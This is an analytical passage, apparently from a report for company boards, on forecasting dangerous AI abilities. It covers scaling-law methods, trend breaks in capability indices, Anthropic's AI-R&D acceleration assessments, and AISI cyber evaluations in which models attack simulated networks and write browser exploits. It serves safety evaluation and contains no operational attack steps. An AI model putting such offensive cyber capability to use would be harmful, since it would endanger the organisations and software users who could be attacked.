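Their method can detect unaided success while it is still very rare, much earlier than an ordinary test would, but it doesn't show progress before unaided success begins. Their formula for the success rate is exp(−*cN*⁻ᵅ), where *N* is the number of parameters and *c* and α are positive constants. Suppose α is 0.3, so that the exponent halves with each tenfold increase in size. A 100-question test will probably register its first success when the success rate is around 1%, and a model ten times larger would then reach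 10%. A tester who can detect one success in 100,000 attempts would see the first sign in a model about 210 times smaller than the one that reaches 10%.

The forecasts they tested were much shorter, reaching only about 2.6 times the compute of the next largest model. On tasks where improvement sped up as models grew, a board relying on the formula would expect the ability later than it arrived.

Repeated sampling is practical for short tasks, but it costs too much for the long attacks that worry people most. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single run of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack can cost $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model. Testers need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from a model that succeeds 1% of the time, which would cost roughly $0.9 million to $1.5 million. A test of 100,000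 runs would cost $300 million or more.

Unlike most other methods, repeated sampling doesn't require anyone to know a solution in advance. It needs only an automatic way to check each attempt and a task that the model can't pass by luck. (To rule out luck, Hu and colleagues had to remove films whose titles were common words.) So it could work on an ability that no model has shown. But if all 100,000 attempts fail, the tester learns only that the success rate is probably below 3 in 100,000, not how close the next model will come.

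In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) forecast how a finished model will behave once far more people use it than tested it. They estimated how likely each prompt in a set was to produce an unwanted behaviour, such as help with dangerous chemistry, and found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of prompts. Their forecasts reached up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. A company could use this method before release to anticipate problems from something the model already does very occasionally, but not to forecast what the next model will be able to do.

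### Teaching the task to a weaker model

A company can forecast its next model's loss, but that forecast alone doesn't give the loss at which a new ability will appear. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to estimate that loss from models that haven't reached it.

They used fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on examples of one task. After fine-tuning, a model's score still stays flat and then climbs, but the climb starts at a higher loss, when the model is weaker. The more examples used, the higher that loss is. Suppose the score starts to climb at a loss of 2.6 with 4,000 examples, 2.5 with 1,000 and 2.4 with 250. Each time the number of examples falls to a quarter, the loss at which the climb starts falls by 0.1. Continuing the pattern down to four examples, about as many as a tester might put in an ordinary prompt,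 gives 2.1, which is the forecast for the model without fine-tuning.

In their version, the score follows

score = *A* × max(*E* − loss, 0) + *B*

so it stays at *B* until the loss falls to *E*, then climbs in a straight line. *E* depends on the number of examples *D*, as *k*(log *D*)ᵅ + *C*, which allows the pattern to bend instead of dropping by equal amounts. The researchers fitted all the constants together.

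They tested the method with copies of open models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, saved at intervals during training, on four benchmarks that included MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Because loss predicted the scores whatever the model's size, a company could use saved copies from one training run instead of training a whole family of models. The forecasts of *E* were within 0.1 of the true value on all four benchmarks. Some came from models trained with only a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear.

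If each doubling of compute lowers the loss by 3%, an error of 0.1 in the loss, such as 2.1 instead of 2.2, corresponds to about a threefold difference in compute. The largest errors could therefore use up most of the fourfold lead, although Snell and colleagues report that many were much smaller. Their method also gives a range of likely values with a fairly long tail, and a board would need to see that range as well as the central estimate.

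Fine-tuning does show progress before unaided success. Using it on a dangerous ability requires correct examples, often a few hundred of them. For hacking exercises, people could write them. For a biological weapon, a file of several hundred correct procedures would itself be dangerous, and so would the model trained on it. (If a company publishes its model's parameters, though, outsiders can do the same extra training, and the fine-tuned score then measures a real danger.)

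A company would still have to work out how large a model must be to reach the critical loss. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to the loss of models with 4 to 34 million parameters and used them to predict the loss of a model with 268 million. Accuracy depended mostly on how many combinations of training settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the parameters, they tried at each model size. With 4 or 16 combinations no regular curve appeared, but with 256 the forecast was accurate. Curves fitted to different samples of runs agreed close to the data but spread apart as they were extended to larger models.

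This work does not show progress before a model succeeds unaided, because it forecasts only loss. Loss is a less reliable guide to ability once the training text changes. Lourie and colleagues also cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale.

### Giving the model part of the answer

Testers can also make a weak model's progress visible by making the task gradually easier. *Hinted Scaling Laws* does this with help from a worked solution to each problem. With truncation, the model sees the beginning of the solution. With masking, it sees the whole solution with some words blanked out. With logit mixing, a stronger model that has read the solution influences each token the weaker one writes.

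Much of the evidence comes from Delphi, a family of models trained at twelve levels of compute, from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. Without help, their scores on GSM8K stayed near zero until 10²² operations. When the models could see half the words of the solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%. The hinted score therefore began to rise at about a thousandth of the compute at which the unaided score did.

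To turn this into a forecast, van Adrichem and colleagues used the fact that hints and compute can substitute for each other. Suppose that seeing half the solution raises a score as much as a hundredfold increase in compute. If a model scores 20% with that hint, a successor with a hundred times the compute should score 20% without help. The researchers fitted a single S-shaped curve to all the scores, with compute and the amount of help as inputs, and then set the help to zero.

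Using logit mixing on only the models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, the researchers forecast the 10²³ model's score of 25.9% to within 3 percentage points. A curve fitted to the same models' unaided scores was 13 points too low, and adding models up to 10²² still left it 12 points too low. Averaging the forecasts from truncation and masking also worked well on other families. In one family, the unaided scores of the two smallest models gave a forecast of nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the hinted forecast missed by 3 points.

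A thousandfold increase in compute would cover several generations of models, so this is by far the longest lead in any of these studies. But the result comes from one family of models trained on one recipe. Truncation and masking, the two methods that don't need a stronger model, made substantial errors in opposite directions when forecasting more than tenfold ahead. The researchers chose the shape of the curve after looking at results from all the models, including the ones they then forecast. The average forecast error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2 when they used only one training run for most levels of compute. Zhao and colleagues' experiments with random seeds suggest this is because a single run may be lucky or unlucky.

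A model may also be too weak to follow a hint, in which case its low score with hints is poor evidence of how far it is from solving the problem alone. Delphi models trained with fewer than 10²² operations scored at most 12% even when they were shown the entire solution except the final answer.

The same paper gives a reason to doubt that loss will work as the smooth measure. The researchers tried to rank seven weak models that had nearly identical scores on part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Ranking them by the loss on a reference solution did no better than chance. Ranking them by one hinted attempt per question was about as accurate as ranking them by six unaided attempts.

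This is harder with coding agents, because a base model, which has only learned to predict text, usually can't operate the tools an agent needs. It learns to use them in post-training, the later stage that turns it into an assistant or agent. Until then, it scores close to zero on agent tests, however much it knows about programming. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict which base models would do well after post-training.

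The researchers started with successful runs by stronger agents on software tasks, replayed each run, and reran the software's tests after every change to the code. They call the step at which the tests first passed the decisive step. They then put the base model in the position just before that step and measured three things: the probability it placed on the successful action, expressed in bits per byte of text, where lower is better; whether it could pick that action from four options; and whether any of several attempts of its own passed the tests.

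These measures' rankings of ten base models agreed closely with the models' rankings after post-training on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. In one set of runs, the rank correlations were between 0.87 and 0.96. HumanEval, a popular test of writing short functions, ranked the models slightly backwards, with a correlation of −0.39, so a board that used it to predict future ability would have been misled.

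To check that differences between companies' post-training weren't responsible, Yu and colleagues gave three of the models the same extra training.

| Base model | Bits per byte on the successful action | Picked it from four options | Passed within 32 attempts | SWE-bench Verified after the same training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.149 | 33.4% | 13.1% | 28.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.100 | 34.4% | 34.6% | 53.1% |
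| Qwen 3.5 35B | 0.092 | 36.2% | 46.9% | 61.2% |

The models rank in the same order in every column, although the multiple-choice scores are so close together that this may be partly luck. Some of the measures agreed less well in other sets of runs.

These measures do give a signal before models succeed unaided, but the warning is only as long as post-training takes. They also rank models without predicting the score any one of them will reach. Ranking ten models of very different strength may be easy even for a flawed measure. Yu and colleagues audited an older multiple-choice test for base models and judged 43% of its 1,682 questions invalid, yet they reproduced that test's correlations with later performance.

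*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) uses a lighter version of the same idea. It gives the base model only the opening steps of another model's run, such as listing the files in a project, after checking that those steps don't reveal the solution. The base model must do the rest, which is closer to the real task, so weak models may still score zero.

### Looking inside the network

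A network may also change internally before its scores do. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that a small network that had grokked modular addition did its sums by treating the numbers as rotations around a circle. They then measured how much of that method was present at each point in training, and found that it had built up gradually while the network was still getting unseen sums wrong.

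This is the clearest case of a smooth measure moving before an ability appears, but the researchers could define the measure only by taking apart the finished network. For an ability that no model has yet, they wouldn't know what to look for. Induction heads are a more hopeful example. Olsson and colleagues found them in models of very different sizes, so someone who had studied them in a small model could have watched for them while training a large one. Berti and colleagues also suggest following grokking during large-scale training by monitoring how consistently a model routes information internally. But an ability such as breaking into a computer network probably depends on many circuits, and some of them may not exist in any small model.

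### Abilities no model has shown

For a dangerous ability that no model has yet shown, there is no stronger model to copy from. That rules out Yu's method in its present form, since the successful runs came from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, which are far ahead of the base models being tested. It also rules out logit mixing for a company's most advanced model. When the researchers had the largest smaller model in the same family act as the teacher and gave it the solution, the forecasts were poor.

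Even when no model has completed an attack, people have broken into well-defended networks, and a record of how they did it could replace the stronger model's run. Testers could let a model take over an attack after the human had completed 80% of it, then 60%, then 40%, and track how much help each new model needed. Van Adrichem's team suggests replaying part of a successful run for agent tests in general, but has not tried it on safety tests. A board could understand the result fairly easily. If the last model needed the first 80% of the attack done for it and the new one needs 40%, the ability is getting closer, even though both score zero unaided.

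Such a test would miss a model that broke in by a different route, because the human record covers only one. It also would not work for an attack that no person has carried out. For those attacks, testers can only use repeated sampling, which requires an automatic way to tell whether an attempt has worked.

False alarms are another gap in the evidence. The main results in *Hinted Scaling Laws* leave out cases where every model in a family scored zero unaided, because the researchers considered them trivial to forecast. A board would want to see those cases, since they would show whether the hinted forecast stays near zero when the ability doesn't arrive.

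## Do capability trends hold from one model to the next?

The simplest forecast a board can make is to extend a line through the scores of past releases, which works only while new models stay near the line. Between 2024 and 2026, some of the most closely watched series rose above their old lines. The effect on a board's forecast depends on whether the rise was a level shift (a one-off step, after which the old rate resumes) or a slope change (after which progress stays faster). A level shift brings every later threshold forward by the same few months, but after a slope change the old line's error grows with every release.

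### One scale for many tests

A single test rarely lasts long enough to show a trend over years, because the leading models get close to full marks and the scores stop telling them apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, gets round this by combining many tests into one number per model. It uses item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates how able each model is and how hard each question is at the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematics tests:

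probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With *a* set to 1, four models of steadily rising ability would do as follows.

| Model's ability (θ) | Easy question (*b* = 0) | Hard question (*b* = 4) |
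|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 88% |

The easy question is nearly useless for comparing models after the second one, and the hard question makes progress look sudden. With enough questions of different difficulty, the method can recover the steady rise in ability. The models don't all need to have taken the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough to link them.

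The index is a kind of smooth score, so people who hold the scoring view would recommend something like it. But like loss, it averages over many tasks, so a model could get much better at one dangerous task without the index rising much.

The other long series is the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR first estimated that time horizons were doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. It noted that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, but that estimate relied on only six data points. For its 2026 update, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and *METR Time Horizons* now puts growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a company's models are four doublings below its threshold, they would reach it in 28 months at the old rate and about 14 months at the new one.

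### The break in 2024

Epoch's April 2026 study tested whether progress had really sped up. It used the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon, the mathematics index and an index built from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code. (The researchers took the logarithm of the time horizon, so that a constant doubling time makes a straight line.)

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The first was a single straight line. The second was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The third was a line with at most one break, at a date estimated from the data. The other five curves bend upwards, and the most extreme of them reaches infinity at a finite date.

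A more flexible curve can nearly always be made to fit past results, so Epoch judged the curves on results that weren't used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date, measured the curve's error over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

The pair of lines predicted best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index together, though some upward-bending curves predicted about as well on each measure alone. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch doesn't commit to a precise growth rate.

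On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Models get only five attempts there and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so the study could have missed a break in the trend.

The curve that did best depends on knowing which models are reasoning models, and nobody could have drawn its second line before such models existed. The study is good evidence that the trend broke and that the new line was useful once several models lay on it. It gives no evidence that the older scores could have predicted the break.

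A chart of model size also shows little of what caused the break. Epoch points to several changes that came within a few months of each other. Developers used more reinforcement learning in post-training and spent more compute on answering each question, and their models began writing out long chains of reasoning. Two models of the same size, trained on the same text, could therefore be on opposite sides of the break.

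Epoch warns that the three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so other skills may not have sped up as much. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the pace will slow from 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' compute. A company can raise that share tenfold without spending much more in total while it is small, but once it is large, spending on reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

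### Anthropic's slope test

Anthropic has a particular reason to watch how fast scores rise, because one threshold in its safety policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates progress, for example by doubling its pace. The trend in scores is therefore part of the evidence on whether a model has crossed the threshold, as well as a possible early sign that one will.

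Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, its 7 April report on the model's abilities and risks, introduced a test of whether the capability trend had changed. Anthropic built its own version of the ECI from about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, so its scores don't match the public ones. It then fitted one line to the record-setting models before a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it. The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one is 1 if the trend did not change.

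The ratio was 1.86 with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, where the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, and 4.3 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, where it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The larger ratio depends almost entirely on the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which came out two months apart. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month later, that ratio would have been roughly 2.9.

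Anthropic tried removing groups of tests and models, and the ratio stayed relatively stable. It also rebuilt the index as it would have stood at each past release, to check whether every new model looks like a break from the trend when it arrives. It was least sure about which tests to include, since a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look better or worse. Most of the tests were also too easy for the model, so its score has wide error bars. The company's separate research tasks were too easy as well. Mythos Preview beat the marks for top human performance on all of them, and Anthropic says they no longer provide evidence that a model falls short of the threshold.

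Anthropic accepted that its scores had begun rising faster but gave four reasons for not crediting AI with a doubling of progress. It interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify and concluded that those people had not had significant help from the models of the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it is least able to make public.

The company also pointed out that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects whatever help earlier models gave, so it can't show how much Mythos Preview will speed up work on its successors. This is a fair defence of the model, but it is uncomfortable for a board, because the evidence that a model has crossed such a threshold may not exist until the next models do.

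The third reason concerned staff productivity. In a survey, technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic argued that research also needs compute for experiments, and that doubling overall progress through productivity alone would take a gain about ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls the survey figure very unlikely if it means that AI is as useful as having every employee work four times as many hours.

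Staff claimed early on that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own, but the company looked into these claims and found them overstated. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

Nine days later, in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line through the eight record-setting results up to Opus 4.6 and got a slope of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 scored about 1.0 point above that line, within the margin of error, while Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above it, or roughly five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it set no record and didn't change the slope ratio.

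This looks like a level shift, in which one model was exceptional and the regular series carried on as before. Mythos Preview may have been much larger than the Opus models, as some outsiders suspected. Opus 4.7 also came out too soon afterwards to show much about whether Mythos Preview was speeding up Anthropic's research.

### What the unreleased models add

A one-off jump and a faster rate of progress can produce the same score for a given model. The table shows how far Anthropic's best model would be above the old trend of 13.6 points a year if the company made a one-off jump with Mythos Preview, or if its progress became 1.9 times as fast in October 2025.

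| Date | One-off step in April 2026 | Faster progress from October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 0 points | 4 points |
| April 2026 | 5.8 points | 6 points |
| July 2026 | 5.8 points | 9 points |
| October 2026 | 5.8 points | 12 points |

The two accounts can't be told apart in April. Anthropic's results up to February fit the step better because they followed a fairly steady line. Only scores from later in the year could distinguish them, and Anthropic hadn't released the strongest models from those months.

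METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, where they had access to internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's index the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

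Anthropic reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in the card for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic hadn't released. These included three that finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In the newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models rule out an explanation that would fit the public models alone, in which Anthropic took one step at Mythos Preview and otherwise kept its old pace.

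The ratio moved little, and 1.7 was already inside METR's interval. The extra models matter for the shape of the curve, because they show the best scores moving further from the old line. A company's directors could ask to see such scores, but outsiders had to wait for METR.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times across different analysis choices, and was only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that this lower figure may have arisen because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR also says that progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up.

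It is even harder to say how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, with other causes playing a large part in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. In informal polls, staff estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them up to twelve times as productive, but METR treats this as very weak evidence. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead used the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Under his assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. Other METR staff disagree, and doubling output per researcher wouldn't double progress.

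Readers can't check much of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. I would treat the rough doubling as the best available estimate, and the 80% as an informed opinion.

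The episode also shows how hard it is to apply a threshold that depends on a trend. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below two, and it allowed that the true figure might be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR published that judgment nearly four months after the models' date of 15 July. METR (2026) had asked Anthropic in May to report more indicators that lead progress rather than follow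 it.

### Hours on the benchmark, minutes at work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technologist Ramez Naam accepts that benchmark scores have climbed quickly but denies that they reflect real work. Using data OpenAI and Google have published on how often their models succeed at internal company tasks of different lengths, he finds that the models reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

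Naam compares these figures with a rule of thumb that a rise of five points on the ECI doubles the 80% time horizon. Estimates made with this rule are about six hours for Google, 41 times its figure, and about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its figure. Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert who knows the code might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold adjustment would leave a three- or fourfold difference. Naam attributes much of the rest to benchmarks that favour clear-cut tasks that a machine can mark.

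If the gap between benchmark and real-world horizons stayed at 33-fold, real-world horizons would follow the same trend with a delay. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so the delay would be about 20 months if horizons doubled every four months. Naam's more serious claim is that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. If that continues, the benchmark trend will overstate real-world progress by more each year.

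The evidence for slower growth covers only a few months at one company. Employees may also give models harder and vaguer work as the models improve, which would hold down the measured horizon while the underlying ability rose. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's speed-up to the company catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up but left open how much came from AI.

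METR and Naam disagree less than their headlines suggest, because METR's doubling applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR says its figure may be too high partly because it used easily checked tasks. Measuring performance even on those tasks is becoming difficult. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

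How useful a general index is to a board depends largely on the kind of task a dangerous ability resembles. Breaking into a computer system is closer to the benchmarks, because it is easy to tell whether an attack worked and a developer can train a model on thousands of practice attempts. Guiding a novice through weeks of laboratory work is closer to the messy jobs in Naam's data, so a quick rise in the index may be a poor guide to how well a model can do it.

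## What happened to cyber test trends in 2025 and 2026

Among dangerous AI abilities, hacking has the best public test record. Outside testers have run the same exercises on successive models. For some models they have published both all-or-nothing scores and smoother ones, so we can check whether the smoother scores moved first.

### The length of a hacking task

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a "narrow cyber suite", a set of self-contained exercises in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, explains how the institute turns the results into a time horizon, which is based on how long the exercises take people. AISI timed people on over a third of the exercises and used experts' estimates for the rest. At an 80% success rate, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of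 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Leaving out any one model changed the new estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI then tested Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both were well above the trend. Between November and April, the horizon would have grown 1.5-fold at the 8-month rate and 2.1-fold at the 4.7-month rate. A board relying on either rate would have underestimated progress.

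AISI wrote in May that it couldn't tell whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. The longest exercise in its suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more, so its tests were too short to settle the question. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. To find the length at which a model starts to fail, testers need exercises that it fails. Six is also a small sample. Taken alone, a perfect score on six exercises doesn't establish the 80% success rate that defines the horizon, because a model that could do only 61% of such exercises would still solve all six about one time in twenty.

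The scores would have been higher if AISI hadn't limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. The cap keeps old and new models comparable, and without it the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. For example, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth long exercise on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. But AISI finds that recent models gain the most from a higher token limit, so the capped scores probably understate both the current level of ability and how fast it is growing.

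### One attack, two scores

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), testers group the steps into nine milestones and give credit for each, so the same runs yield both a smooth score for partial progress and an all-or-nothing score for completing the attack.

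Except for the first row, the figures below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and its May update. The first row comes from *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a wiki summary of AISI's March results, so it deserves less trust.

| Model | Average steps completed (out of 32) | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Best model 18 months before Opus 4.6 | under 2 | none |
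| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | none |
| Mythos Preview, as first tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | shown only on a chart | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | shown only on a chart | 6 of 10 |

The average number of steps completed provided warning, because it had reached half the attack before any model finished, while the completion score was still zero. Predicting the date of the first completion from the average would have been much harder. A straight line through the first two rows rises by about three-quarters of a step a month and would reach all 32 steps nearly two years after Opus 4.6, but the first completion came about two months after that model. Some runs can finish before the average reaches 32, and according to the wiki summary, Opus 4.6's best single run had already completed 22 steps.

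The multiplied-steps arithmetic from the 20-step example gives a better forecast here. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard and a run ends at the first failure. An average of 16 steps then implies that the model succeeds at about 95% of steps and finishes 22% of its runs. An average of 22 implies a 46% chance of finishing. The actual results were lower, at none out of ten and three out of ten. This would happen if a few steps were much harder than the others, though ten runs are too few to be sure. AISI saw one such obstacle in its other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview at first failed to complete it because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, so the result showed little about how well it could attack the equipment.

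With only ten runs, chance can also change the completion counts a lot. A model that finishes one run in five on average would finish none out of ten about one time in nine, so Opus 4.6 may have been closer to finishing than its zero suggests. Three out of ten and six out of ten could come from the same underlying success rate.

Some of the difference between the two Mythos Preview rows is probably real, however, because the later version also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. AISI calls this version a newer checkpoint, meaning a copy of the model that Anthropic saved later. AISI concluded that a notable jump in ability doesn't always need a new release. A board that sees one row of results per product would miss this jump, because the product name didn't change.

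### Finding a flaw and using it

To break into software, an attacker must find a flaw and then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to make the software do what the attacker wants. AI scores on tests of these two skills followed very different trends in early 2026.

CyberGym tests an early part of the work. The model gets descriptions of 1,507 flaws from real software and must make the program crash for each one. It gets no partial credit on a single flaw, but the total can climb gradually because there are so many flaws of varying difficulty. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude's success rate on CyberGym doubled in the four months to early February. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, reports scores of 66.6% for Opus 4.6 and 83.1% for Mythos Preview.

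The Firefox test covers the harder part. Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Anthropic wanted to know whether it could also exploit them. Anthropic ran several hundred attempts, at a cost of about $4,000, and got two working exploits. Even those worked only in a test environment with some of the browser's defences removed. When Anthropic turned the experiment into a benchmark for Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits and got partway on 29 more. The benchmark allowed 250 attempts, so the success rate went from around 1% or less to 72%. (The earlier attempts were less controlled, so the comparison is rough.)

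CyberGym scores would not have warned anyone of that rise in exploit writing. If the doubling ended at Opus 4.6's score, the success rate rose about 33 points in four months and then only 16 more with Mythos Preview, which looks like a slowdown. Epoch AI has since used a corrected score of 74% for Opus 4.6, which cuts Mythos Preview's gain to nine points. CyberGym scores were nearing the maximum while exploit writing was improving sharply.

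The test also measured the wrong part of the job. Opus 4.6 could already find flaws and crash programs, but exploit writing was holding it back. Anthropic said publicly in March that the model was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. The company had therefore identified the weak step, as the consequence view would recommend, but it lacked a graded measure of that step. ExploitBench, which gives credit for each of 16 levels of control over a program, could have shown progress toward a full exploit, but its developers released it only after Mythos Preview.

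The two early successes gave some warning, and Anthropic called them concerning, but they were a poor guide to how fast the skill would improve. Hu and colleagues fitted a formula to small models in which an exponent halves for each tenfold increase in size. If exploit writing followed that formula, raising the success rate from 1% to 72% would take nearly four tenfold increases. Mythos Preview can't plausibly have been thousands of times larger than Opus 4.6, so either the formula doesn't fit this skill or something other than size produced most of the gain.

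Anthropic published the result of two successes on 6 March 2026. According to its system card, it had given its own staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview, the stronger model, on 24 February. The published result therefore came ten days too late to warn anyone outside the company before the model was in use. The company's own testers would have known sooner, but probably by weeks rather than months.

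### A release for a few partners

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not offer it to the public. It gave access, for defensive work only, to organisations that maintain important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, write that the model's ability to develop exploits was one of the main reasons for restricting access. Their greatest concern was that it could combine partial exploits into complete attacks.

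Anthropic notes in a footnote to the system card that its safety policy did not require the restriction. Managers decided to hold the model back after looking at what it could do. No crossed threshold triggered the decision, which was the most cautious Anthropic had made about a release. Test scores played some part, but Anthropic says the model had reached the ceiling of nearly all its existing cyber evaluations, including a perfect score on the 35 Cybench challenges the company ran, and that the company had come to rely more on trying the model on real software.

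Anthropic did get some warning during training, though not from the scores of earlier releases. Early signs suggested that the model would be very strong in general, and the company was worried enough to hold, for the first time, a 24-hour review before letting staff use the model widely. The announcement came six weeks after internal use began.

Holding a model back gives defenders time only until somebody releases an equally good one. In July, AISI compared GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it had tested, with the leading closed models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's safeguards. GLM-5.2 came out in June and was about as good as Opus 4.6 on the narrow suite and as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on the longer ranges. It therefore lagged the closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten in earlier measurements.

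### How far ahead of the trend

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber tests into one index, adapting the method behind Epoch's general capabilities index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the linear trend that the best models had followed since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. A board relying on that trend would have expected a model as strong as Mythos Preview in about November 2026, but it arrived in April.

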